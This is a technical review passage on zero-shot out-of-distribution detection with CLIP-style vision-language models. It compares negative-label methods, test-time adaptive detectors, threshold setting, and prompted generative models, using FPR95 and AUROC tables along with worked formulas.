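| MCM | 32.2% | 38.8% | 46.2% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
| True names of the unknown classes | 1.5% | 7.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% | 14.7% |

On iNaturalist's plant images, the WordNet labels do almost as well as the true names. WordNet contains many plant names and ImageNet's class list very few, so the method has many relevant labels to use. The gap between WordNet labels and true names is wider for scenes and textures.

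Part of NegLabel's gain over MCM comes from the choice of prompt rather than the negative labels. Jiang and colleagues tried eight prompts on this test and kept the best one. With "A photo of a [name].", which is closer to MCM's usual prompt, NegLabel's FPR95 was 36.8%, and its advantage over MCM was 7 points instead of 18.

### How many names, and how far away?

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of many labels with a simplified model. Each negative label either matches an image or doesn't. It matches an ID image with probability $p_1$ and an OOD image with a higher probability $p_2$, and the detector counts the matches. If the $M$ labels match independently, both counts are roughly normal, and

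$$\text{FPR95} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma_1 - M(p_2 - p_1)}{\sigma_2}\right), \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{M p_i (1 - p_i)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difference between the average counts grows in proportion to $M$, but their spread grows only with $\sqrt{M}$. If $p_1$ is 5% and $p_2$ is 10%, FPR95 is about 32% with 100 labels, 12% with 200 and practically zero with 1,000.

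The average FPR95 on the same four test sets shows that real labels do not behave this well. The random words also come from WordNet.

| Negative labels | Farthest words | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.2% | 45.0% |
| 200 | 46.2% | 41.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.1% | 35.7% |
| 10,000 | 25.4% | 34.7% |
| 50,000 | 31.7% | 34.0% |

The 100 farthest words are useless, probably because they resemble no image, whereas 100 random words do about as well as MCM. Choosing distant words helps only with thousands of words, and at 10,000 this choice accounts for about half of NegLabel's advantage over MCM. Random words are therefore a useful control for any new way of choosing names, much as random strings were in Miller and colleagues' experiments.

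*Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) extends the model to explain why performance peaks and then declines. NegLabel adds the words farthest from the class list first, so each later word is closer to it and more likely to match an ID image. As the selection approaches the whole dictionary, $p_1$ rises towards $p_2$ and the labels become worse at separating ID from OOD images.

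A larger dictionary doesn't solve this. Many of its extra words are too obscure to match any image, which lowers the average $p_2$, and others are near-synonyms, which break the assumption of independence.

Chen and colleagues instead invented names by combining adjectives with very general nouns, such as "white creature", "valuable item" and "communal place". Each name can match images from many classes, which raises $p_2$. The names also duplicate few of the existing ones, because they group images by a shared property instead of by class. Their method, CSP, adds these names to the WordNet words, and its reported FPR95 is 7.9 points lower than NegLabel's.

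EOE, the method of *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), replaces the dictionary with a language model that suggests classes likely to be useful as outliers. This can give common, visual names in place of a dictionary's rare words. But the list for ImageNet also shows the approach's weaknesses. It consists largely of landscapes and weather, includes both "Aurora borealis" and "Northern lights", which are the same thing, and contains "Beach sunset", although ImageNet has a class for beaches.

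*CLIPScope* (2024) adjusts each image's score by class likelihoods, in the manner of Bayes' rule, and takes negative labels from both the words nearest to the class list and those farthest from it. Using both is meant to cover more kinds of unknown image, but the nearest words are also the most likely to match ID images.

### When a negative label rejects the wrong image

A negative label can cause a false rejection without matching an ID image better than the true class does. Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *NegRefine*, give an example in which a threshold of 0.91 accepts 95% of ID images. With one listed name and one negative label, the score falls below 0.91 as soon as the negative label's similarity comes within 0.023 of the listed name's:

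$$0.01 \times \ln\frac{0.91}{0.09} \approx 0.023$$

They also show four ImageNet images that CSP wrongly rejected. The last column below gives the score calculated from only the two best listed names and the two best negative labels.

| True class and its similarity | Best negative label and its similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| daisy, 0.319 | "blue-eyed african daisy", 0.348 | 0.03 |
| beach, 0.275 | "costa rica", 0.315 | 0.02 |
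| bee, 0.302 | "tickseed sunflower", 0.319 | 0.14 |
| necklace, 0.289 | "pinnate-leaved item", 0.291 | 0.32 |

An African daisy is a daisy, which is on ImageNet's list, so its name should not have been a negative label. CLIP tends to prefer specific names to general ones, so it may match a picture of an African daisy to the negative label instead of to "daisy". NegLabel's 5% rule may help to let such names into the negative labels, because it ignores the 50 listed names most similar to each candidate. The rule excludes a dog breed missing from the list, which resembles more than 50 listed breeds, but it can admit "African daisy", which closely resembles only a few listed names.

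The beach photo does not show Costa Rica, but CLIP probably learned to associate the country with beaches. In the other two cases the negative label is a fair description, since the bee is sitting on a flower and the necklace is shaped like a leaf. The images are still ID because they show a listed class.

NegRefine treats these causes separately, using a language model to check whether each of CSP's negative labels is a proper noun and whether it is a subcategory of any of the ten most similar listed names. This removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories. Ansari and colleagues did not use WordNet's own hierarchy to find subcategories because it is unreliable for this purpose. For example, it places "african daisy" and "daisy" on the same level.

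When an image matches both kinds of name, NegRefine measures its similarity to the two names combined. The bee photo has a similarity of 0.344 to "bee and tickseed sunflower", up from 0.319 for the flower alone. Adding a listed name that doesn't belong in the picture should raise the similarity much less. NegRefine adds a second term to the score that grows with this increase.

Many weak matches can lower an ID image's score as much as one strong match. Suppose an ID image has a similarity of 0.30 to its class and 0.21 to each of 10,000 negative labels. No single label comes close to the class name, but together they outweigh it, and the score is 0.45. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, found both kinds of error among ImageNet images. In one case, the fern name "Amauropelta" matched a picture of a triceratops better than "Triceratops" did.

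NegLabel's groups largely prevent the second kind of error. With 100 labels per group instead of 10,000, the same image scores 0.99 in every group. Grouping also limits the damage from one bad label, which can lower the average of 100 groups by at most 0.01. But the same limit applies to a correct label, so the detector works best when an unknown image matches negative labels in many groups. On balance, grouping lowered NegLabel's FPR95 from 28.2% to 25.4%.

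Xu and colleagues attribute the errors to NegLabel measuring distance between words, while CLIP was trained to compare images with words. A word can therefore be far from "triceratops" as text and still match pictures of one. Their method, InterNeg, averages the image vectors of some training images for each listed class. It accepts a candidate word only if the word is farther from every class's average than that class's own name is. During testing, it also turns images it confidently rejects into more negative vectors. Xu and colleagues report an FPR95 3.5 points below that of earlier methods on the standard test, but unlike NegLabel, InterNeg needs images of the listed classes to select words.

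Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, correct for bad labels statistically instead of trying to find them. They treat the dictionary as a mixture in which an unknown share $\pi$ of the words are related to a listed class and the rest are true negatives. If $\bar{u}$ is the average of $e^{n/\tau}$ over words from the dictionary and $\bar{v}$ is the same average over words related to the listed classes, the average over true negatives is

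$$\frac{\bar{u} - \pi\bar{v}}{1 - \pi}$$

Multiplying this by the number of negative labels gives the second term in the denominator of NegLabel's score. They estimate $\bar{u}$ using words from dense regions of the dictionary, which they consider the most representative, and $\bar{v}$ using slightly altered versions of the listed names. The approach needs no language model to judge each word, but someone has to choose $\pi$, because estimating it would require labelled data.

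### Results on cleaner test sets

Ansari and colleagues compared several of these methods on test sets where few images labelled as unknown show a known class. They avoided Places, for example, because about 60% of the images in a manually checked sample showed an ImageNet class. People checked the images in NINCO and Clean by hand. All figures are FPR95, measured using CLIP-B/16 with ImageNet-1k as the class list.

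| Method | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Clean | NINCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOC | 91.0% | 70.0% | 81.1% | 78.7% | 80.2% |
| MCM | 32.2% | 41.0% | 57.8% | 79.3% | 52.6% |
| GL-MCM | 17.4% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 74.4% | 44.5% |
| CLIPN | 19.1% | 30.4% | 41.6% | 66.5% | 39.4% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 68.7% | 35.1% |
| CSP | 1.5% | 28.9% | 38.8% | 68.7% | 34.5% |
| NegRefine | 1.5% | 23.9% | 33.2% | 62.0% | 30.1% |

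Negative labels still help, with NegLabel 17 points below MCM on average, but CSP's advantage over NegLabel shrinks from 7.9 points to 0.6. One likely reason is that a contaminated test set rewards false rejections. If beach photos count as unknown although "beach" is on the list, a detector scores better by rejecting them, and CSP's names include general terms for places that could match such photos. NegRefine's 4.4-point improvement over CSP is more convincing, because it comes from accepting more genuine ID images. Its filter alone lowered FPR95 by 2.6 points, and its second scoring term alone lowered it by 2.8.

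The improvement varies widely by dataset. NegLabel cuts MCM's FPR95 by 30 points on iNaturalist but by only 11 on NINCO, where CLIPN does slightly better than NegLabel.

### The missing siblings

The main objection to NegLabel is that it discards the names a user would need most for near-OOD images. Suppose the class list contains "husky" and many other breeds but not "malamute". NegLabel won't use "malamute" as a negative label because it is too similar to the listed classes. If a picture of a malamute has a similarity of 0.31 to "husky" and at most 0.25 to any negative label, it scores above 0.99 and the detector accepts it as in-distribution.

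Adding "malamute", with a similarity of 0.33, lowers the score to 0.12. But it can also cause real huskies to be rejected. If a picture of a husky has a similarity of 0.33 to "husky" and 0.32 to "malamute", its score falls from nearly 1 to 0.73, which is below a threshold of 0.91. Adding a sibling class helps only if the model separates the two classes by a large enough margin.

Jiang and colleagues' results partly answer this question, since a negative label can work without being the right name. With 100 ImageNet classes as known and ten similar ones as unknown, NegLabel had an FPR95 of 40.2%, compared with 60.0% for MCM. The size of this gain is uncertain because Ansari and colleagues measured 52.9% for NegLabel after removing one known class that overlapped with an unknown one.

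Stronger evidence comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark whose unknown images come from ImageNet's validation set. It compares WordNet's distant words with GPT-generated names for near siblings of every listed class. Averaged over the VLMs tested, the sibling names lowered FPR95 from 74.6% to 58.6%, and they beat both WordNet and EOE for every model. The objection therefore holds for distant words but not for negative labels in general.

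The improvement was 6.8 points for CLIP-B/16 and 22.2 for the much larger MetaCLIP2-H/14, perhaps because the larger model is better at telling siblings apart. Even with the sibling names, the average detector accepted more than half of the unknown images.

Sibling names and distant words also complement each other. A combined list of about 24,600 names did better than either part alone on several other test sets, including NINCO. Anyone who generates sibling names still has to remove synonyms of the listed classes. *NegAS* (2026), which applies negative labels to object detection, discards generated names that are too similar to a listed one, such as "sofa". A strict similarity limit could also remove useful siblings, so NegRefine's question about subcategories may be a better filter than distance alone.

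Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, share Ye and colleagues' objection to any fixed list, and add that such a list cannot adjust to the images that arrive. Their method, CoEvo, uses the test images to find new negative labels as it runs. They report that it reduces FPR95 on ImageNet by 46% compared with strong negative-label methods. This must be a relative reduction, since NegLabel's FPR95 on the standard test is 25.4%. Such a detector could add "malamute" to its negative labels after malamutes begin to appear, but its score for an image then depends on which images came before.

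## What may a method use and still be called zero-shot?

Zero-shot detection usually means using no ID images in training or at test time. Miyai and colleagues contrast it with few-shot detection, which uses a few. Every detector has to process ID images to accept them, so the rule has to mean that the detector does not learn from them. MCM scores each image separately and stores nothing, so one image cannot affect the score of another. CoEvo stores test images, many of them ID, and adds negative labels as it runs.

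| What the method uses besides a pretrained model and the class names | Examples | Contact with ID images |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | MCM | scores them one at a time |
| an outside word list or a language model | NegLabel, EOE | scores them one at a time |
| extra training on other images | CLIPN | scores them one at a time |
| a stream of unlabelled test images | CoEvo | learns from those in the stream |
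| a few labelled ID images | LoCoOp, NegPrompt | trains on them |

Papers differ on what a zero-shot method may use. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, call their method zero-shot, while Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, list it among methods that require training. Hu and colleagues list their own method as "training-free", although it adjusts class vectors by gradient descent on test images. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* instead sorts methods by the unlabelled data they receive: none, a large set in advance, a single batch or a continuing stream.

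### Teaching CLIP to say "no"

CLIP handles negation badly. When Wang and colleagues compared pictures of a dog and a cat with prompts such as "a photo without the dog", CLIP failed to match them correctly. CLIPN uses a second text encoder for negative descriptions. This encoder starts as a copy of CLIP's text encoder and is trained while the image encoder stays fixed. CLIPN also replaces negative phrases such as "a photo without" with learned vectors.

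If an image has similarity $s$ to a text and $s^{no}$ to the "no" version of that text, the probability that the "no" version is the right one is

$$p^{no} = \frac{e^{s^{no}/\tau}}{e^{s/\tau} + e^{s^{no}/\tau}}$$

CLIPN learns from captioned web images. Training lowers $p^{no}$ for an image's own caption and raises it for the captions of other images, since a picture of a dog is also a picture without a cat. A second objective pushes the two vectors for each caption in opposite directions.

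Suppose the class list is "cow", "cat" and "fish", and the image shows a dog. The ordinary softmax gives 15%, 80% and 5%, and the values of $p^{no}$ are 90%, 70% and 95%. CLIPN can use these in two ways:

- **Competing to win** considers only the best class. "No cat" has a probability of 70% and "cat" 30%, so the detector rejects the image.
- **Agreeing to differ** multiplies each class probability by $1 - p^{no}$ and gives the remainder to an extra OOD class. "Cat" keeps 24%, "cow" 1.5% and "fish" 0.25%. The OOD class gets about 74%, so the detector again rejects the image.

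On the standard ImageNet test, CLIPN's average FPR95 is 31.1%, 11.6 points below MCM's. Some of this gain may come from the starting model. CLIPN builds on a CLIP trained on the public Laion-2B collection, whereas the MCM figure matches the one Ming and colleagues had already published for OpenAI's CLIP.

CLIPN uses no images collected for the listed classes, but its 12-million-image training set surely contains many pictures of common ones, such as dogs, as does CLIP's pretraining data. If "no ID images" ruled out every picture of a listed class, no CLIP-based detector would be zero-shot. The phrase must therefore mean that a method uses no images selected because they show the listed classes.

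### Few-shot methods for comparison

LoCoOp and NegPrompt do use such images. LoCoOp learns a better prompt for the class names from a few labelled images. It treats the parts of these images that don't show the class, such as the background, as stand-ins for unknown images and pushes the class prompts away from them.

NegPrompt learns several negative prompts per class, also from ID images alone. *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes its two training stages. The first learns an ordinary prompt. The second freezes that prompt and trains the negative prompts to match ID images poorly, stay reasonably similar to the ordinary prompt, and differ from one another. The similarity objective keeps the negative prompts related to the class, since an unrelated prompt would also match ID images poorly.

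NegLabel, which uses no training images, has an FPR95 of 25.4% on the standard test. LoCoOp and NegPrompt, which train on a few labelled images, have 28.7% and 23.0%. A good word list therefore helps about as much as a few labelled images on this test.

### Learning from the test stream

AdaNeg, which Yabin Zhang and Lei Zhang introduced in 2024, was one of the first detectors to learn from test images. It starts from NegLabel's score and stores the vectors of images that score as clearly in-distribution or clearly out-of-distribution. It then compares each new image with these stored vectors as well as with words, and combines both comparisons into a final score. Its average FPR95 is 18.9%.

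AdaNeg's negative words never change, and Tang and colleagues designed CoEvo to update both words and images:

1. Score the image against the words and the stored images, giving the words 80% of the weight.
2. Compare the score with a cut-off estimated from recent scores. If it is too close to call, learn nothing from the image.
3. If the image is probably OOD, add the five dictionary words most similar to it as negative labels. If it is probably ID, add the five least similar.
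4. Store the image's vector with the listed class or negative label it matches best.
5. Score the image again, now giving the stored images 80% of the weight.

Updating only the words lowered FPR95 from 25.0% to 21.8%, updating only the stored images lowered it to 17.4%, and updating both lowered it to 10.2%, 46% below AdaNeg's figure.

CoEvo helps much less with near-OOD images. On the two near-OOD test sets of the OpenOOD benchmark, its AUROC is 75.4%, against 75.2% for NegLabel. Step 3 may be the reason, because CoEvo can learn the word "malamute" only from malamutes it has already scored as likely OOD. If "husky" is on the list and "malamute" is not, a malamute may at first get a very high score. CoEvo then stores it as an example of a husky and adds words that have nothing to do with dogs.

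For near-OOD images, *ANTS* (2025) picks out suspicious test images and the listed classes they resemble, then has a generative VLM write negative labels for them. This can supply the names of sibling classes, but it requires a second large model.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, learn a new negative vector from each suspicious image instead of looking for a word. They put an artificial word into the prompt "a photo of …" and adjust it for 30 steps. If $t$ is the resulting text vector, $v$ the image vector and $\mu_c$ the average image vector of listed class $c$, each step reduces

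$$1 - \cos(t, v) + \frac{\lambda}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(1 + \cos(t, \mu_c)\right)$$

The first part pulls the new word towards the image, and the second pushes it away from the $C$ listed classes. The second part is included because some suspicious images are in fact unusual ID images, and a negative label that matched them would cause more false rejections.

When Yang and colleagues added learned negatives without safeguards, FPR95 was 44.3%, much worse than NegLabel with its fixed list. Dividing the negatives into randomly mixed groups, much as NegLabel does, lowered it to 9.9%, and pushing them away from the listed classes lowered it to 6.7%. TINS also scores each image again after learning from it, so an image that at first looks out-of-distribution helps create the negative label that then lowers its own score.

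### Are class names poor stand-ins for images?

Hu and colleagues raise a more basic objection to detectors that use the text vector of a class's name as its prototype, the reference point to which images are compared. Earlier work found that CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of their shared space, and Hu and colleagues argue that this makes text vectors unsuitable as prototypes.

Their argument starts with an ideal case in which labelled images are available. Let $z_i$ be the vector of image $i$, and let $\pi_{iy}$ be the probability that the best possible classifier gives to class $y$ for that image. The best prototype for class $y$ then points in the direction of

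$$\sum_{i \in y} (1 - \pi_{iy})\, z_i \;-\; \sum_{i \notin y} \pi_{iy}\, z_i$$

It is a weighted sum of the class's own images, with more weight on those the classifier is unsure about, minus images of other classes that it might confuse with this one. The best prototype is therefore always a combination of image vectors and lies in the subspace $S$ that they span. A text vector $r$ may lie partly outside $S$. If $r_S$ is the part inside, the squared distance from the text vector to the best prototype is at least

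$$2\left(1 - \lVert r_S \rVert\right)$$

If the part outside has length 0.6, the part inside has length 0.8, and the squared distance is at least 0.4. Hu and colleagues conclude that better prompts alone cannot close the gap.

The theorem does not show that the gap harms detection. The part of a text vector outside $S$ is at right angles to every image vector, so it adds nothing to any similarity and matters only because it leaves less length for the part inside. The bound may also be zero in practice, because CLIP-B/16's vectors have 512 coordinates and tens of thousands of images would normally span all 512 dimensions, leaving nothing outside $S$. Text vectors could still be poor prototypes, but showing that would require experiments.

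The method built on this argument learns prototypes from the test stream:

1. Start with the text vectors of the class names and of NegLabel's 10,000 negative labels.
2. Compute NegLabel's score for each new image.
3. If the score is at least 0.95, adjust the prototypes of the listed classes, using CLIP's own class probabilities in place of true labels. If it is at most 0.05, adjust the negative prototypes in the same way. Otherwise, change nothing.
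4. Score the image with the current prototypes.

The adjustments get smaller as more images arrive. Hu and colleagues offer a proof that the procedure converges, but the proof uses a property of projection onto convex sets, and the unit sphere on which the prototypes lie is not convex.

The method lowers average FPR95 to 12.8% on the standard test. On OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, its FPR95 is 52.9%, against 69.5% for NegLabel, and its AUROC is 85.8%. A version that uses only the class names and the stream has an FPR95 of 30.5%, compared with 43.9% for MCM in the same table.

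These gains don't prove that the gap was the problem, because the learned prototypes also contain information about the test images. Replacing text with images doesn't always help. Ming and colleagues' Mahalanobis baseline, built from real training images, did much worse than MCM on ImageNet, although it also measured distance differently.

### Hidden use of ID data

TINS takes 16 training images of each listed class, or 16,000 for ImageNet. It uses their averages to choose its initial negative labels, train new ones and filter the results. InterNeg, which TINS builds on, also needs such images. Yang and colleagues still list both under "zero-shot methods" in their CIFAR comparisons, in a group described as using no training on ID or extra data. Both belong with the few-shot methods, and they also use the test stream.

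Test results can also influence a method through its settings. Yang and colleagues chose three of TINS's settings using the same ImageNet test on which they report its main results. *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DDE, which keeps only the negative labels that best separate suspected OOD images from suspected ID ones. It keeps 500 labels for ImageNet and 100 for narrower class lists. Keeping 1,000 on ImageNet lowers its main measure of accuracy from 78.0% to 71.3%. A user with only class names would have no labelled test images for choosing this number.

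The table groups methods by the images they learn from. All results use CLIP-B/16 with ImageNet-1k as the class list.

| Method | Images it learns from | FPR95, standard test | FPR95, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | none | 43.9% | 79.0% |
| NegLabel | none | 25.4% | 69.5% |
| CLIPN | captioned web images | 31.1% | – |
| LoCoOp | a few labelled ID images | 28.7% | – |
| NegPrompt | a few labelled ID images | 23.0% | – |
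| AdaNeg | test stream | 18.9% | 67.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | test stream | 12.8% | 52.9% |
| CoEvo | test stream | 10.2% | 64.6% |
| DDE | test stream | 9.8% | – |
| InterNeg | test stream and labelled ID images | 14.0% | 65.4% |
| TINS | test stream and labelled ID images | 6.7% | 57.9% |

On the standard test, the methods that learn from the stream do better than the few-shot methods, but the stream gives them a lot of information. ImageNet's validation set contains 50 images of each class, about three times as many as TINS takes from the training set, though without labels. The unknown images in each test also come from a single collection, so what a detector learns from the first plants or textures applies directly to the next ones.

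### When unknown images are rare or arrive in a different order

A detector that learns from suspicious images depends on most of them being OOD. Suppose 5% of ID images and 80% of OOD images look suspicious. If the stream contains equal numbers of ID and OOD images, about 6% of the suspicious images are ID. If there are 100 ID images for every OOD image, that share rises to 86%.

Tang and colleagues tested different mixtures of ImageNet images and SUN's scenes.

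| ID : OOD | NegLabel | AdaNeg | CoEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 100 | 23.0% | 28.0% | 17.0% |
| 1 : 10 | 20.5% | 14.0% | 6.7% |
| 1 : 1 | 21.6% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| 10 : 1 | 25.9% | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| 100 : 1 | 19.7% | 17.4% | 14.8% |

Both adaptive methods work best with balanced streams. CoEvo's advantage over NegLabel shrinks from 16 points to 5 when unknown images are rare, and AdaNeg does worse than NegLabel when ID images are rare.

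The extreme rows are imprecise. The 1 : 100 test has only 100 ID images, and all its results are whole percentages. This suggests that FPR95 here is the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. If so, AdaNeg rejects only five more ID images than NegLabel. NegLabel doesn't adapt, so the variation in its results, from 19.7% to 25.9%, gives some idea of the noise.

A larger test by Yang and colleagues confirms the problem with rare unknowns. On the same pair of datasets, TINS had an FPR95 of 2.5% with 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD images, and 12.2% with 500,000 ID and 10,000 OOD images. Many real systems would receive unknown images even less often.

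The order of the test images also affects results. Yang and colleagues ran TINS on the four standard OOD datasets in sequence without resetting it. FPR95 on Textures was 10.1% when it came first but 37.2% when it came last, because the stored negatives by then described plants and scenes. Keeping surplus negatives in reserve and periodically returning some to use reduced the higher figure to 22.8%. Hu and colleagues' method varied less, with averages between 12.6% and 13.5% across four orders. They also claim a large advantage over AdaNeg under these conditions, but the AdaNeg figures they give are identical to its results on the ordinary test.

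Showing a detector all the ID images before the OOD images, or the reverse, can even make it look better. TINS's average FPR95 was 6.7% with mixed images, 3.6% with ID images first and 5.6% with OOD images first. For InterNeg, the figures were 14.0%, 4.1% and 9.1%. If ID images come first, the detector scores them before it has learned many negatives and scores the OOD images afterwards, which may widen the gap between the two groups' scores for reasons unrelated to the images' content. If OOD images come first, the detector cannot mistake an ID image for an unknown one while it builds up its negatives. Hu and colleagues' method got slightly worse in both cases, at 13.3% and 13.8%.

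### Where to put the threshold

Finding the threshold used for FPR95 requires ID images, and researchers take it from the labelled test set afterwards. A user with only class names can rank images but doesn't know where to start rejecting them. *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification* (2024) points out that most detection papers avoid this problem by reporting AUROC or FPR95.

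A threshold from another task may not work, because MCM's scores shrink as the class list grows. NegLabel's scores always lie between 0 and 1, but the midpoint has no special meaning as a threshold. In Ansari and colleagues' example, the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images was 0.91.

CLIPN offers one option, which is to reject an image whenever "no" is more probable than "yes" for the best class. This rule needs no ID images, but it isn't guaranteed to accept 95% of them, or any other chosen share.

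CoEvo and DDE instead estimate a threshold from the stream. They look for the value $\delta$ that divides recent scores into the two tightest groups:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\left[\text{Var}(S_i : S_i > \delta) + \text{Var}(S_i : S_i \le \delta)\right]$$

For scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.20, the threshold falls between 0.85 and 0.30. Zhu and colleagues found that this rule did nearly as well as the best fixed threshold, which a user couldn't have known in advance. DDE's combined accuracy on ID and OOD images fell only from 78.0% to 76.9% as the share of OOD images rose from 10% to 70%.

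The rule assumes that the scores form two groups. If the stream contains only ID images, with scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80, the rule will still separate the last image and reject it. Testing with 10% to 70% unknown images doesn't test this weakness, which should be greatest when unknown images are very rare. The user also can't choose how many ID images the rule wrongly rejects.

Rejecting ID images lowers classification accuracy, a loss that AUROC and FPR95 do not measure. In a stream that mixed ImageNet with SUN, plain CLIP classified 53.4% of the ID images correctly, down from 66.6% when there were no OOD images to reject. DDE's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 65.6%.

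A user who can collect some ID images can calibrate a guard on them. The images don't need class labels, but the user must know that each one shows something on the list. A threshold set to accept 95 of 100 representative images would typically accept about 93% to 97% of future ID images. The system would no longer be strictly zero-shot, but the detector itself could still work from class names alone.

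## Can a generative model detect unknown inputs by being asked?

A generative VLM such as GPT-4o takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. The simplest baseline for detecting unknown inputs with such a model is to list the classes in the prompt, add "none of these classes" as an option, and ask which option fits the image. The added option covers everything outside the list, so the user doesn't have to find negative labels.

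A choice between options separates accepted from rejected images but doesn't rank them, and both AUROC and FPR95 need a ranking. Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024), in *Reflexive Guidance*, therefore asked for confidence scores as well:

1. List the class names and "none of these classes", and explain when to choose the last option.
2. Ask for the best option and for a confidence between 0 and 100 in every option. The confidences need not add up to 100.
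3. Show two sample answers, one that picks a listed class and one that rejects the image.
4. Apply a softmax to all the confidences. The highest value among the listed classes is the image's score.

Simpler prompts had failed. Without the rejection option, the models often replied to an OOD image with a name that was not on the list, sometimes the right one. When the prompt included only one sample answer, they tended to copy it whatever the image showed.

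Kim and colleagues tested models from 2024 on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, and on the unknown images that the OpenOOD benchmark pairs with it. To save money, they used 23,031 images, a quarter of the total. OpenCLIP is a small CLIP model trained on public data, and NINCO is one of the two near-OOD sets.

| Model | Valid answers | Accuracy on ID images | FPR95, NINCO | FPR95, all OOD | AUROC, all OOD |
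|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 100% | 87.4% | 62.3% | 61.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 89.8% | 22.3% | 23.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.9% | 88.8% | 21.6% | 33.0% | 85.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4% | 86.1% | 52.9% | 49.0% | 73.7% |
| InternVL2-26B | 62.7% | 90.2% | 82.6% | 76.0% | 61.6% |
| InternVL2-76B | 97.4% | 88.3% | 100% | 100% | 74.1% |

GPT-4o accepted about a third as many NINCO images as OpenCLIP. However, Kim and colleagues scored only valid answers, and about one in seven of GPT-4o's answers was invalid. Excluding these images explains little of the gap, because OpenCLIP's FPR95 was still 59.3% on the images that GPT-4o gave valid answers for.

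The invalid answers matter more in practice. Of GPT-4o's 3,342 invalid answers, 3,225 were statements that it could not identify the image or help with it. Kim and colleagues report that failures were spread evenly across the datasets, which would leave about 14% of the ID images without a valid answer. If the system treats these images as rejected, it can't accept 95% of ID images at any useful threshold.

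The comparison also lacks a strong baseline. Kim and colleagues gave OpenCLIP only the class names and did not run NegLabel or a larger CLIP model on the same images. The generative models are now several generations old, so the ranking in the table is mainly of historical interest, but the difficulties with scoring apply to any model that outputs its confidence as text.

### Why an FPR95 can be exactly 100%

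On iNaturalist's plant images, InternVL2-76B had a very good AUROC of 95.6% but the worst possible FPR95, 100%, because almost all of its scores were either 0 or 100.

Suppose a detector gives only two scores, and the higher one goes to a share $t$ of ID images and a share $f$ of OOD images. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + t - f}{2}$$

Its FPR95 is $f$ if $t$ is at least 95%. If $t$ is lower, the only threshold that accepts at least 95% of ID images accepts everything, so FPR95 is 100%.

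| Accepted ID images | Accepted OOD images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 92.5% | 10% |
| 94% | 5% | 94.5% | 100% |

The second detector is arguably better, but its FPR95 makes it look useless. The same thing happened to InternVL2-76B, whose FPR95 on iNaturalist was 100% in the larger sample. When Kim and colleagues tested it on a smaller sample, its FPR95 was 2.2%, while its AUROC was almost unchanged at 96.4%. By the formula, it accepted 95.1% of the ID images in the smaller sample, just above the required 95%. It must have accepted slightly less than 95% in the larger one.

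GPT-4o used values between 0 and 100 more often, but coarse scores probably affected its results too. On SSB-Hard, the other near-OOD set, its FPR95 was far lower than OpenCLIP's (39.0% against 71.5%), but its AUROC was only slightly higher (81.4% against 78.4%). If a model gives full confidence to both an unknown bird and a listed one, no stricter threshold can separate them. OpenCLIP's scores vary continuously, so a user can always reduce false acceptances by tolerating more false rejections.

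The softmax can add more ties. At a temperature of 1, leads of 40 and 90 points both give a probability that a computer normally rounds to exactly 1. Anyone who repeats this baseline should therefore keep the raw confidences. They should also report the shares of ID and OOD images that the model accepts when it simply chooses an option, which describe a nearly binary detector better than FPR95 does.

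### Letting the model name what it sees

Kim and colleagues' own method, ReGuide, has the generative model write negative labels for each image. The model first suggests 20 class names that are visually similar to the image and 20 that are not. It then receives the original prompt with these 40 names added to the options. If it chooses one of the added names, the detector rejects the image.

For example, one model first labelled a doughnut "bagel", which was on the class list. In the second stage, it changed the label to "chocolate dipped donut", one of its own suggestions.

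The test used 5% of the benchmark, including 400 ID images. The table pools all the unknown images, and the last column gives the false positive rate when the threshold accepts 90% of ID images.

| Model | AUROC, before → after | FPR95, before → after | At 90% recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 63.1% → 93.2% | 73.1% → 10.3% | 73.1% → 10.2% |
| InternVL2-76B | 75.3% → 90.6% | 44.5% → 64.4% | 44.5% → 8.9% |
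| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.6% | 19.3% → 25.7% | 15.6% → 4.0% |

Basing the names on the image was important. InternVL2-26B's FPR95 fell only to 62.6% when GPT-4o chose, from the class list alone, one set of 40 names for all images.

For the two stronger models, AUROC improved but FPR95 got worse. Kim and colleagues attribute the worse FPR95 to a few ID images with doubtful labels, not to a fault in the method. For example, a picture of a toy ape is labeled "chimpanzee", but GPT-4o chose its own suggestion, "monkey figurine".

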